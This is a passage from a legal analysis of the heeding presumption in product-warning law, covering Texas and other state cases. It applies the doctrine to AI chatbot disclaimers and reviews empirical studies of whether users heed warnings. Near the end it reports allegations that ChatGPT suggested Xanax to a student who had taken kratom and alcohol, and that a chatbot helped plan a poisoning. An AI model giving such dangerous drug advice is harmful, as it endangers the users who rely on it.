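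Sascon, the paving contractor that added the 2,000-gallon tank, never checked the plate or the manual. Its owner testified that he would not have had so large a tank installed if he had known a full one would overload the truck. Sascon filled the tank only at construction sites and drove at three to five miles per hour, and assumed the next owner, Cantu, would do the same. One of Cantu's owners noticed that the fenders hit the tires on bumpy roads when the tank was full. Cantu welded spacers to the frame but did not check the weight. It then sent Ricardo Saenz and Josué Ramirez to a site more than 100 miles away, and they died when a tire blew out at highway speed.

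A jury assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to General Motors and 30 percent to Sascon. With punitive damages, General Motors owed more than $4.8 million. An appeals court upheld the judgment because General Motors had not rebutted the presumption that people would have heeded an adequate warning.

The Texas Supreme Court reversed the judgment and awarded the families nothing. General Motors did not dispute that the warning was inadequate, so the court accepted that it was. The court also accepted that the presumption applies when a maker gives no warning at all. But if a user ignored an instruction that would have prevented the injury, the court will not presume that the user would have followed a better one.

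The court then considered each of the faults that the appeals court had found in the warning:

- **No information about the center of gravity.** The families' case was that the truck weighed too much, and the plate already listed the maximum weight.
- **Unclear wording, mixed in with other instructions.** This could matter if somebody had read the warning and misunderstood it, but nobody at Sascon or Cantu had read it.
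- **No mention that the truck could roll over.** Someone who read the plate might have thought that only the warranty was at risk. Again, nobody had.

The court considered a warning too inconspicuous to give reasonable notice "hardly better than no warning at all," and would have given the families the presumption if they had shown that General Motors' warning was that inconspicuous. The families argued that the company should have put a sticker near the gear lever. The court replied that a maker can always make a warning bigger and brighter, and that drivers become less likely to notice any one warning as others are added to the dashboard. It asked only whether the plate gave reasonable notice, and found no evidence that it did not.

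Justice Lloyd Doggett wrote in dissent that Texas law had always required an adequate warning, and that an inadequate one should count as no warning. The majority had repeated the saying that you can lead a horse to water but can't make it drink. Doggett thought a badly warned consumer was more like "a horse led nowhere and then blamed for being thirsty." He also described evidence that the plate was too easy to miss. A representative of the company that added the tank had testified that it would not have added the tank if the warning had been more conspicuous, and several other witnesses had seen no warning about overloading on the truck. Justice Bob Gammage, dissenting separately, thought General Motors had no duty to warn about every later modification, but he would have upheld the judgment because the company had not made that argument. He also objected that nobody could know whether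 people would have noticed a warning that was not buried in a manual.

The majority seems right about a warning's content, because better wording can't help a person who never looks at it. The dissenters have the better argument about prominence, because failing to read a warning is good evidence of carelessness only if the warning was easy to see. There was testimony on both sides about whether it was, so that was a question for the jury.

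A Texas appeals court applied *Saenz* strictly in *Gillespie v. Century Products Co.* (1996), after a five-month-old girl died in a car accident. Her father had installed her car seat facing forward. He had looked at the pictures on one side of the seat but had not read the label on the other side, with instructions to face an infant toward the rear. He testified that he would have obeyed the label if he had read it. Plaintiffs in most warning cases want to prove this, but Justice Green concluded from it that the existing label would have been enough, so a better one could not have made the difference.

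### The limit in *Chandler v. Gene Messer Ford*

*Saenz* protects a maker only if the warning it gave would have prevented the injury. In *Chandler v. Gene Messer Ford* (2002), a seven-year-old boy suffered a severe head injury when the passenger airbag of his parents' Ford Aspire inflated. A label on the sun visor cautioned that an airbag could seriously injure "small children." The boy's father admitted that he had not read Ford's warnings and had thought airbags were soft, like pillows.

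Ford relied on *Saenz*, but Texas's 11th Court of Appeals sent the warning claim back for trial. A reasonable parent might not have thought that "small children" included Philip, who was seven and weighed more than 60 pounds. Ford's manual used the phrase for children who were generally four or younger and weighed 40 pounds or less. If the label did not cover Philip, reading it would not have saved him, so his father's failure to read it did not defeat the presumption.

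The court presumed that a man who ignored one label would have read another. It relied on an earlier case in which a worker who had not read a warning about wet concrete was burned by "washout," the concrete left over after a job. The earlier court conceded that a label's wording makes no difference to someone who reads nothing, but it kept the presumption to encourage makers to write proper warnings and consumers to read them. So in these cases the presumption is partly a policy about incentives and partly a guess about what one person would have done.

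The manual in *Chandler* also advised parents to put children in the rear seat when possible, because accident statistics suggested they were safer there. Following that advice would have kept Philip away from the airbag, and the court's failure to explain why the advice fell outside *Saenz* is a weakness in the decision.

The same argument could arise over the notice that a chatbot can make mistakes and that users should double-check its answers. A developer would argue that a user who ignored this advice can't claim the presumption, because checking would have revealed the error. The user would reply that the notice identified the danger no better than "small children" did, or was too inconspicuous to count.

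### What triggers the presumption

The plaintiff must first prove that the maker should have given a warning and that any warning it gave was inadequate. Even then, the Indiana Supreme Court explained in a 2009 case, the presumption establishes only that the user would have read and obeyed a warning (quoted in Bexis 2014, a defense lawyer's blog post surveying the law of every state). The plaintiff must still show that obeying the warning would have prevented the injury.

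States disagree about which side has the burden when a user may already have known of the danger. In *Pavlides*, AMF had to prove that Sam Pavlides knew. In Missouri, the presumption applies only if the plaintiff first shows a genuine question about whether the user lacked that knowledge.

The presumption also depends on the type of risk. In *Thomas v. Hoffman-LaRoche* (1992), the Fifth Circuit distinguished risks that people can prevent from risks that come with any use of the product. Users can avoid the first kind by following a warning, so it's reasonable to presume that most would. But a patient warned about a drug's unavoidable side effects can only choose between taking the drug and going without it, and for most patients taking it is safer. The court therefore would not presume that a warned patient, or the patient's doctor, would have refused the drug. It would presume only that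 the doctor would have taken the extra risk into account. Bexis adds that millions of people smoke despite decades of public warnings.

Under *Thomas*, it would be hard to presume that Sam Pavlides would have given up his boat if that were the only way to avoid the danger. It is much safer to presume that he would have installed an alarm or an automatic pump, because either would have removed most of the risk and let him keep the boat.

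### What rebuts it, and what happens next

The maker can rebut the presumption with evidence that this user would have ignored a warning or already knew the information it would have contained. In many states, an admission that the user never read the existing label is enough, with exceptions, such as for inconspicuous warnings. Maryland's highest court has also allowed a maker to show that the user had a personality that "clearly would have ignored warnings," and North Dakota admits evidence of a user's antisocial character that a court would normally exclude.

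The effect of this evidence depends on which burden the presumption shifted. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point, and a party that fails to meet it can lose before the jury considers the question. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury that a fact is true, which in civil cases usually means more likely true than not. If the jury can't decide, the party with this burden loses.

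In Texas, the presumption shifts only the burden of production. Once the maker offers contrary evidence, the presumption disappears, and the plaintiff must persuade the jury without it. The jury doesn't weigh the presumption as evidence, but it can still draw reasonable inferences from the facts behind it. New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Kansas and Oklahoma have similar rules, and Vermont's highest court has also written that a presumption disappears when met with such evidence. In Arizona, the judge decides whether the maker has produced enough evidence, and the jury never hears about the presumption.

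A few states seem to give the presumption more force. In Arkansas and Louisiana, the maker must offer evidence that "persuades the trier of fact" that a warning would have been futile, which seems to shift the burden of persuasion. Bexis found no Arkansas decision on whether the heeding presumption disappears, as most presumptions in that state do. North Dakota requires the maker to show that the user would more likely than not have ignored the warning. Maryland takes a middle course, usually letting the jury consider the presumption alongside the maker's evidence.

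### An example with 100 injured users

In an invented example, 100 people took a dangerous combination of drugs because a chatbot told them it was safe, and each suffered $1 million of harm. A study finds that 30 percent of similar users would have stopped if the service had warned them. The missing warning therefore caused about 30 of the injuries, but nobody knows which 30.

Without a presumption, each plaintiff has to show a more than 50 percent chance that he or she would have complied. If the study is the only evidence, all 100 lose and the developer pays nothing, although it caused about $30 million of harm.

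If the presumption applies and the developer offers no evidence, all 100 plaintiffs win on causation. If they also prove the rest of their claims, the developer owes $100 million. The developer would therefore try to use the study. If the judge accepts it as contrary evidence, a presumption that moves only the burden of production disappears, and the plaintiffs again have to prove causation without it. If the presumption moves the burden of persuasion, the developer has to convince the jury that each user would probably have ignored the warning. A jury that applies the study's 70 percent figure to each user will agree, and the developer again pays nothing.

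The two kinds of presumption produce different results when the jury isn't sure how much weight to give the study, perhaps because it was small or because participants were more or less careful than they would be at home. The table shows who would win on causation if the plaintiff had no other evidence.

| Rule | The developer offers no evidence | The jury believes the study and applies it to the plaintiff | The jury can't decide |
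|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Presumption moves the burden of production | Plaintiff | Developer | Developer |
| Presumption moves the burden of persuasion | Plaintiff | Developer | Plaintiff |

The second row holds only if a study of other people is enough to rebut the presumption, and a court might well decide that it isn't. Many people ignore warnings, and if that general fact were enough, a maker could defeat the presumption in every case, which would make it pointless. The Texas court's examples of rebuttal, such as blindness, drunkenness and poor judgment, all concern the particular user.

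More basically, a group rate can't settle one person's case because it describes a mixture of people who would have complied and people who wouldn't, and evidence about one plaintiff can show which kind of person she probably was. Suppose that in a group of 100 with the 30 percent rate, 24 of the 30 who would have complied habitually asked a pharmacist before trying a new drug, while only 14 of the other 70 did. Of the 38 people with that habit, 24 would have complied, which is about 63 percent. A plaintiff who proves she had the habit therefore turns a losing case into a winning one, even without a presumption. For the 62 people without the habit, the figure falls to about 10 percent.

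A higher group rate would create the opposite error. If 60 percent of users would have complied, and the jury applied that figure to every plaintiff, all 100 could win without a presumption, including the 40 whom a warning would not have helped. A presumption determines who wins when evidence is missing, but it doesn't make the total damages match the harm the missing warning caused.

### Henderson and Twerski's criticism, and the reply

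In a 1990 article, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski argued that the presumption does not solve the problem of proof and may make it worse. Lack of evidence hurts plaintiffs in some cases and defendants in others, but the presumption always favors the plaintiff. It helps even plaintiffs who have plenty of evidence, and never helps a defendant who can't find out how a stranger would have behaved. They thought courts should examine the evidence on causation case by case.

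In *Saenz*, the Texas Supreme Court called this criticism "far more logical than practical," because Henderson and Twerski had proposed no rules for examining the evidence. The court agreed that comment j, which only protects sellers who warn, does not logically support a presumption for users. It kept the presumption because, without it, plaintiffs would have to make self-serving statements to get their case to a jury, and the families of dead users might have no evidence to offer.

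This reply is convincing for a modest presumption like the Texas one, which lasts only until the defendant produces some evidence. It is less convincing where the burden of persuasion shifts to the defendant, because a maker may then have to pay when neither side can show what the user would have done. The Montana Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1993 partly on the ground that a defendant is no better placed than a plaintiff to prove how the plaintiff would have reacted. That is true of a company that sells ladders, but the developer of a chat system may have months of the user's conversations, including responses to earlier cautions.

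Henderson and Twerski later had more influence than most critics because, as they recount, they served as reporters for the 1998 Restatement and helped write its rules on warnings. The Restatement contains no heeding presumption, and its notes call comment j's language "unfortunate." While it was still a draft, the law professor Mark Geistfeld argued in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* that leaving the presumption out was a mistake, because sellers will have too little incentive to warn about unavoidable risks if plaintiffs have to prove causation.

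Geistfeld therefore wants the presumption to apply to the risks for which the Fifth Circuit in *Thomas* found it least believable. Both positions make sense, because the court was deciding what a particular patient would probably have done, while Geistfeld is concerned with whether companies will warn future patients.

### Which states use it

JD Supra's *50 state heeding presumption survey*, compiled by a defense law firm, counts 16 states that expressly recognize the presumption. Its latest case is from 2018, and Bexis's survey is from 2014, so some states may have changed their position since. Taken together, the two surveys show roughly this:

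| Position | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Courts apply the presumption | Arizona, Arkansas, District of Columbia, Indiana, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, Massachusetts, Missouri, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio, Oklahoma, Utah, Vermont |
| Courts apply it only in some kinds of case | Pennsylvania, Texas |
| Courts reject it, or a statute makes the plaintiff prove causation | Alabama, California, Connecticut, Minnesota, Montana, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Virginia |
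| Unsettled, or little or no state authority | Florida, Georgia, Illinois, New York and most other states |

Pennsylvania limits the presumption to products that people have to use at work, on the theory that consumers can choose what they use. That reasoning would exclude most people who chat with a model at home. New York's highest court wrote in 2016 that the burden of proving the injured person would have heeded a warning "falls squarely on plaintiffs," but the remark was not necessary to its decision.

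The presumption is less certain in Texas than the state's history suggests. Texas courts don't apply it when a doctor has prescribed a drug. In *Martinez*, the tire case, the Texas Supreme Court followed the 1998 Restatement instead of comment j, and in 2008 the Fifth Circuit doubted that the presumption would survive for prescription drugs after that change. But in *Chandler*, decided four years after *Martinez*, a court still applied it to an ordinary consumer product. Texas has therefore weakened comment j's protection for sellers but kept, at least for some products, the presumption that its courts derived from the comment to help users.

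California matters most for the current AI cases because a San Francisco court is handling a group of the death suits against OpenAI. Both surveys report that California does not recognize the presumption, citing a 2010 appeals court decision, *Huitt v. Southern California Gas Co.* Plaintiffs' lawyers agree, and Plaintiff Magazine's *A warning about your failure-to-warn case* cautions that California has not extended comment j to help plaintiffs. In an unpublished opinion in another 2010 case, a California appeals court wrote that the argument for a presumption "borders on frivolous." A family suing under California law will therefore probably need evidence that somebody would have acted on a warning, such as the user's habits or a parent's testimony.

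A court in California doesn't always apply California law. If the user lived and died in Missouri, the family could argue that Missouri law, with its presumption, should govern causation. Bexis advises lawyers to consider which state's law applies because the states differ so much. Arguing for his home state's law would not help James Gates, who says his wife used ChatGPT to plan his poisoning. He comes from North Carolina, where a statute requires the plaintiff to prove that the lack of a warning caused the harm.

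Florida is harder to classify. JD Supra lists it among the states that do not recognize the presumption, but also reports that no Florida state court has discussed it, which would leave the question open. Bexis found one decision that comes close, *Sta-Rite Industries v. Levey* (2004), in which a state appeals court wrote that "it must be assumed that a sufficiently emphatic warning would have made the difference." The court did not call this a presumption or cite any authority for it. Federal courts in drug cases have treated Florida law as requiring the plaintiff to produce evidence that a warning would have been heeded.

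The federal judge in Vandana Joshi's suit over the Florida State University shooting may therefore have to predict what the Florida Supreme Court would do. Federal judges have often made such predictions in favor of plaintiffs. Bexis counts at least 11 states where they recognized a heeding presumption that the state's own courts had not adopted, and he thinks the judges overstepped their authority. The *Garcia* court, which also applied Florida law, did not need to predict this to decide the motions to dismiss.

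## Whether people who use chat systems notice and follow warnings

The heeding presumption rests on a guess that people follow the warnings they are given. Researchers have tested that guess on product labels, license agreements and web browsers, and more recently on chatbots. For a warning to help, a person normally has to notice it, understand it, believe it applies to what they are doing, and act on it. Some people fail at each of these steps, and the step where most fail depends on the kind of warning.

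### How a chat service differs from a boat

Sam Pavlides's one obvious chance to turn down the Robalo 236 boat was before he paid for it. Chat users often have no such moment. They can start within a minute, usually for free, and somebody who signs up to write a cover letter has no reason to study a notice about drug doses. This makes them less likely to heed a warning at the start. But heeding a later warning is much easier than giving up a boat, because they can keep using the chatbot and take one question to a pharmacist.

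People also use chatbots repeatedly and for almost anything, which makes them less likely to heed a warning. A regular user may see the warning under the text box thousands of times, nearly always next to a harmless answer, and so learns that it can safely be ignored. The same warning also has to cover recipes, taxes and medicine, so it can't indicate which answers to worry about.

A chat service can warn a user about a drug interaction while the user is deciding whether to swallow the pills, whereas Pavlides would have read a manual weeks before the plug came out, if at all. This timing should make users considerably more likely to heed the warning, provided the software detects the danger.

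But the conversation continues after the warning, and the model's next reply may contradict it. That never happens with a printed label, and this difference makes users less likely to heed the warning.

The service can also refuse to answer or end the conversation, whereas General Motors had no way to stop an overloaded truck. A refusal protects users whether or not they heed warnings. It may lead them to ask someone better informed, although they may ask another chatbot instead.

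Finally, a chat service can record what it showed and what the user typed next. In *Saenz*, by contrast, the court had to rely on testimony about whether anyone had looked at the plate on the truck's doorjamb. A company can also use the record to find out which warnings work and to show a stronger one to a user who ignored the first.

### Labels and license agreements

The broadest evidence on ordinary products is *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), a meta-analysis of 243 results from 66 articles. For labels about using a product safely, the correlation between the label and behavior was 0.39, where 0 means the label made no difference. If half of a study's participants saw the label and half of all participants behaved safely, that correlation would mean about 70 percent of the warned group behaved safely, compared with 30 percent of the unwarned group. For labels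 meant to get people to cut down or stop using a product, the correlation was 0.18, or about 59 percent compared with 41 percent.

This fits the distinction in *Thomas* between taking precautions and giving up a useful product. Advice to check a dose with a pharmacist is a warning about safe use, while advice to a lonely teenager to spend less time with a chatbot belongs with the weaker kind of warning, which asks the user to give up a useful product.

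The meta-analysis also suggests that people don't always pass through the stages in order. Safety labels affected people's judgments (0.21) less than their behavior, so some people apparently follow a label without changing their minds about the risk.

These averages come mostly from labels that people had some chance of seeing. License agreements show how few people look when they have to click to find the warning. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

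*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler 2012) used the same kind of browsing data and found that making a license more prominent had little effect on how many shoppers read it. The few who did read it were equally likely to buy the product regardless of its terms. Anthropic states in its terms of use that detailed answers can be seriously wrong. If chat users behave like software shoppers, practically none of them have read that statement.

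### Browser warnings

Web browsers are a better comparison for chat systems because they can interrupt people at the moment of risk and record what they do. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Each warning filled the page and let users leave or continue to the site. The warnings concerned malicious software, phishing (sites that trick people into giving up passwords) and sites whose identity the browser could not verify. The table shows how often users continued.

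| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Unverified connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

So most people heeded five of the six warnings. People heeded warnings much less often in earlier laboratory studies. In two of them, between 55 and 80 percent of participants continued past a slightly older version of the Firefox connection warning. Nearly half of the participants in one study said they did so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Most experiments on AI disclaimers are also artificial, so they may understate how carefully people behave when their own health is at stake.

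The high figure for Chrome's connection warning probably reflects false alarms. Warnings about malicious software and phishing were nearly always right, but connection warnings often appeared because a harmless website was badly set up. Akhawe and Felt also found signs of habituation, the tendency to stop responding to something that keeps appearing. Users continued past the most common connection error 82 percent of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. For the rarer expired-certificate error, they continued 57 percent of the time and took about a second longer. This pattern is consistent with habituation, but the study was not an experiment, and expired certificates may have surprised people more.

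The permanent line under a chat window resembles Chrome's connection warning, but it doesn't interrupt the user. Suppose a model gets one drug question in 500 dangerously wrong (an invented figure). A notice on every drug answer would be a false alarm 499 times out of 500, and users would soon learn to skip it. If the service could identify the riskiest tenth of the questions, and these included all the dangerous errors, a notice on only those answers would be warranted one time in 50. Most of the notices would still be false alarms, but users would see a tenth as many.

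Past experience also affects whether people heed warnings. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, found that Chrome users' responses to malware warnings depended on their history with the website. Similarly, someone who has had months of good answers from a chatbot may be less likely to heed a warning when using it.

Browser users rarely looked for an explanation of security warnings. They clicked Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6 percent of connection warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened the technical details. Very few chat users will therefore read a fuller warning if they have to follow a link to it.

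Google later redesigned the connection warning so that its layout and colors steered users toward the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37 to 62 percent. But eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* reports that relatively few people understood the threat or which data were at risk, whichever wording the researchers tried. A court that asks whether a warning gave a fair indication of the specific risks could therefore find the redesigned warning inadequate, even though far more people heeded it.

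### Experiments with AI disclaimers

The most direct test of the notice that ChatGPT users see is a randomized trial, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026). In the trial, 186 fourth-year medical students read three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, the students read an argument for the other, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Half of the students also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed 15.9 percent of their decisions to match the advice when they saw the notice, compared with 15.3 percent when they did not.

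The trial's title slightly overstates its result. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have halved the odds of following the advice or more than doubled them. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people in earlier research gave to advisers, and Kıyak and colleagues point out that a warning can do little to lower trust that is already low. Someone who believes whatever ChatGPT tells them about a drug might have reacted differently to the notice.

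A disclaimer did help in an earlier experiment. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) randomly assigned 400 experienced US crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, to four groups. The workers answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated two quantities from pictures, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem, because the chatbot might not know the full context.

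On the logic questions, when the chatbot's advice would not have helped, people kept their own answer 44 percent of the time without the disclaimer and 56 percent of the time with it. They followed good advice 66 percent of the time without the disclaimer and 71 percent with it. Neither change was clearly significant alone, but a combined measure of how well people told good advice from bad improved from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The disclaimer did not clearly improve that measure on the estimates.

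The session took about ten minutes, so nobody had time to get used to the disclaimer. The researchers doubted that the effect would last through long use and suggested that such messages might work best for new or occasional users. That is a serious limitation for a product that people use every day.

More specific warnings seem to work better than general ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with plausible but false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, warnings about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. In another, people caught more errors when they had a description of where the system tended to fail, and this held in three fields.

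A visible mistake also works as a specific warning. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contradicted themselves. This offers little protection to somebody asking about drugs, because the most dangerous answer is wrong but consistent. A meta-analysis of vaping warnings, described in UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions*, similarly found that warnings about particular health harms were more effective than warnings about addiction on most measures, including intention to quit, though intentions are weaker evidence than behavior.

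### Confidence labels and reminders that the user is talking to a machine

A chat service could also label each answer with the model's confidence in it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this with 5,151 people in *When Should I Trust This?*. Each person saw a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, either with no label or with one of five labels showing confidence or sources. The labels had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answer was, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were skeptical of the medical answers whatever the label.

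The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have taken the advice. In the interviews that preceded it, some people read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One of the eight interviewees assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that," which means a high-confidence label on a wrong answer would be worse for her than no label.

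The evidence on reminders that a chatbot is a machine is even thinner, although California requires some chatbots to give them to minors every three hours. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) summarizes inconsistent findings from earlier research on telling people that they are dealing with AI. Labels sometimes made people more cautious or harder to persuade, particularly if they felt misled, but experienced users often ignored them. None of this research covered people several hours into an emotional conversation. No published trial appears to have tested whether a reminder every three hours changes what a teenager believes or does, so the statute's interval is a guess.

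### What people say they check

Most chatbot users say they check the answers they get. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 68 percent said they always verify factual content and only 8.5 percent said they rarely verify anything. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* reports that 75 percent of healthcare students surveyed in Saudi Arabia knew that models can give wrong information, and 72 percent said they would not trust them blindly.

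*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines 489,283 exchanges from ordinary chatbot use. In about 369,000 of them, the user replied to an answer that could be checked. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of those replies and carried on without doing so in the rest.

The two figures don't measure the same thing. A user who looks up an answer elsewhere and finds it correct may not mention this in the chat. The exchanges may also be atypical, because they came from people who had shared their conversations or agreed to let researchers use them. But in one respect the logs probably overstate how often users check answers, because "Are you sure?" counted as a check even though the user was only asking the same system again.

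Biswas and Lin also found that about 32 percent of the chatbots' answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent included a written web address. Some services show sources in other ways, so the second figure understates what users could inspect. Even so, advice to check important information is harder to follow when the answer mentions "studies" without naming one. Answers that expressed uncertainty tended to be followed by more questions and objections, with a slight tilt toward questions, though this is only a correlation.

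A small survey shows why self-reports deserve little weight. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice and to score, from 1 to 5, how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 for a bold disclaimer at the end, 3.26 for a banner at the top, and 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer. People evidently reported being influenced by warnings they had not seen. One respondent said that a disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. If that reaction is common, a general disclaimer could do some harm, but a survey this small can't show how common it is.

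### How often models add medical warnings

Chat users can heed a warning in an answer only if the model includes one. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* measured how often models stated that they were not medical professionals or not qualified to give medical advice. The researchers asked each model 500 common medical questions, three times each. The average rate fell from 26.3 percent for 2022 to 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025.

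The 2022 figure is uncertain because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. But disclaimers also declined among OpenAI's models alone, from 26.3 percent of answers for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5 percent for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Across all the years, disclaimers were rarest in answers about drug safety and interactions, where a mistaken user might need them most. They appeared in 2.5 percent of those answers, compared with 12.6 percent of answers about mental health.

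Some newer models have not continued the trend. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models, including several released in 2026. A similar disclaimer appeared in 11 percent of the answers. Whether a user sees it depends mostly on the model. Twenty-one of the models gave the disclaimer in fewer than 2 percent of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91 percent. The researchers found no clear pattern by company or generation.

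Advice to see a professional is far more common. The 2025 study excluded it from its count, but Flathers and colleagues counted it separately and found it in 85 percent of answers. That figure comes from an automated judge. In a sample that human coders also checked, the coders found the advice in 74 percent of answers and the judge found it in 85 percent. The rate was 95 percent when the question came from a patient or a relative and 66 percent when it read like a clinician's note. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models gave this advice in essentially every answer to patients and relatives, but said that they were not qualified in at most 1 percent of those answers.

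Current models nearly always tell people to see a doctor but rarely explain why their own answer might be wrong. They can be specific about the dangers of a drug. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for anxiety, all but two included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that the drug was not the first choice. Such warnings are useful, but a user who reads one may trust the rest of the answer more, including any mistakes.

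Advice that appears in 95 percent of answers, like the line under the chat window, does not show which cases are urgent. The cases in the study included ordinary grief and everyday stress as well as schizophrenia and anorexia. A person who has read "talk to a professional" after asking about a bad week at work may not notice when the same advice is urgent.

Both studies sent single questions directly to the models, not through the consumer apps. The apps add their own instructions and notices, so ordinary users may see different rates.

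### Where most warnings fail

Users rarely notice warnings in license terms because almost nobody opens the terms. Failure to notice is probably also the main problem with the warning line under a chat window, although no published study seems to have measured how many people still see it after a month.

Once a general warning is prominent, noticing and understanding it are no longer the main difficulty. The medical students presumably understood that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and most people who use chatbots have heard this by now. But a general warning gives them no reason to doubt the particular answer in front of them, which is easy to believe when it is fluent and detailed. Most people who read a general warning therefore probably understand it but don't believe that it applies to them now. This is an inference from several kinds of study, because only two of the 18 studies in the review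 by Blanchard and colleagues examined skepticism and only six examined checking. Nearly all of them measured whether people ended up relying on the answer.

Making a warning more prominent may achieve little by itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people get a dangerous answer about a drug. Of these, 300 notice the warning under the chat window, and one in ten of those doubts the answer enough to ask a pharmacist, so the warning protects 30 people. If the company made the warning impossible to miss, it would protect 100, and the other 900 would still take the drug. If the company instead left the warning where it is but reworded it so that half of the people who notice it are worried enough to ask, it would protect 150, and doing both would protect 500.

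The stages matter less when a warning interrupts people and offers a simple way out. Many Chrome users turned back without understanding the threat, because the warning page made turning back easy. A chat service could copy this by withholding the dose and showing a button that calls a poison center or a pharmacist. The company would then be relying on the product's design at least as much as on the user's willingness to heed a warning.

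### What researchers have not measured

No published study appears to have measured whether people follow warnings about severe harm during long conversations with a chatbot. The experiments used diagnoses on paper, admission-test questions and short passages of advice, and most participants saw a disclaimer only a few times. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help. Nobody knows whether the hundredth such message has any effect, or less effect than the first.

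No one seems to have measured how often a model's later replies undo an earlier warning, either. A researcher could test this fairly easily with harmless material by showing people a warning, letting half of them ask the chatbot whether to take it seriously, and comparing what the two groups do. Little is known about whether people are more careful when the subject is dangerous. Blanchard and colleagues note that none of the studies they reviewed varied the subject. Two other studies did. People were skeptical of medical answers in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, but they trusted medical passages most in Todkar's small survey. Neither study measured whether anyone checked the advice or acted on it.

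Some of these gaps exist because no ethics board would let researchers recommend a lethal dose to people to see how many ignore the warning. But chat companies could study warnings they already show, much as Akhawe and Felt did with browser users who had agreed to share their data. A company could randomly show two versions of a drug notice and count how many users opened the link to a pharmacist and how many later mentioned having taken the drugs anyway. The second count would miss everyone who never came back to the conversation, including anyone who died.

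Google published the 70.2 percent figure for its own failing warning, along with a plan to test improvements. No chat system developer appears to have published a comparable figure for its notices.

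## How the presumption applies to mistaken, distressed and malicious users

To apply the heeding presumption to a chat user, a court has to decide what warning the service should have shown, what following it would have meant, and whether the user had any reason to follow it. In *Pavlides*, the Fifth Circuit presumed that users act to reduce the risk to themselves. Someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together wants to reduce that risk. Someone thinking about suicide may want to on some days and not on others, and someone planning a murder intends to cause harm.

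Most of the suits discussed here are in California courts, and California doesn't recognize the presumption. Unless another state's law governs, the families will have to prove that the user would have heeded a warning, which a Missouri court would presume. The arguments are much the same either way, because evidence that would rebut the presumption in Missouri would also weaken a family's proof in California.

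### The student who asked about drugs

A 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died after taking alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug. According to eWeek, his parents allege that he asked ChatGPT questions he was afraid to ask elsewhere. On his last day he told it that kratom had made him nauseous, and it allegedly suggested Xanax instead of medical help. His parents say he wanted reassurance and not a way to die.

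A useful warning would have appeared above that answer and said that the chatbot can miss dangerous combinations, that sedatives taken with alcohol or kratom can stop breathing, and that a poison center gives advice by phone. To follow it, he would only have had to skip the Xanax and put up with the nausea. *Thomas* supports the presumption for precautions of this kind. It would be much harder to presume that he would have followed a warning to give up kratom, which he had chosen to take.

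The wording also matters because he may have been afraid to ask other people about drugs. If so, following the advice to "ask your doctor" would have meant doing what he was avoiding. A warning he could follow without confiding in anyone he knew would have been easier to heed.

OpenAI could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that every adult knows not to mix sedatives and alcohol. But that knowledge is less useful to someone whose trusted source has just recommended the sedative as a remedy. OpenAI could also point out that earlier versions of ChatGPT sometimes refused questions about drugs and that he kept asking. His persistence shows that he wanted an answer, but a refusal without a reason doesn't show how he would have reacted if given one.

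Alcohol is the more serious problem for his parents. The Texas Supreme Court lists drunkenness among the facts that can rebut the presumption, and if he was already drunk when he read the answer, he may not have taken in a warning. His parents could reply that he had asked about drugs on earlier days. They allege that GPT-4o used his history of drug use to shape its replies. If so, the service had the information it needed to warn him while he was sober.

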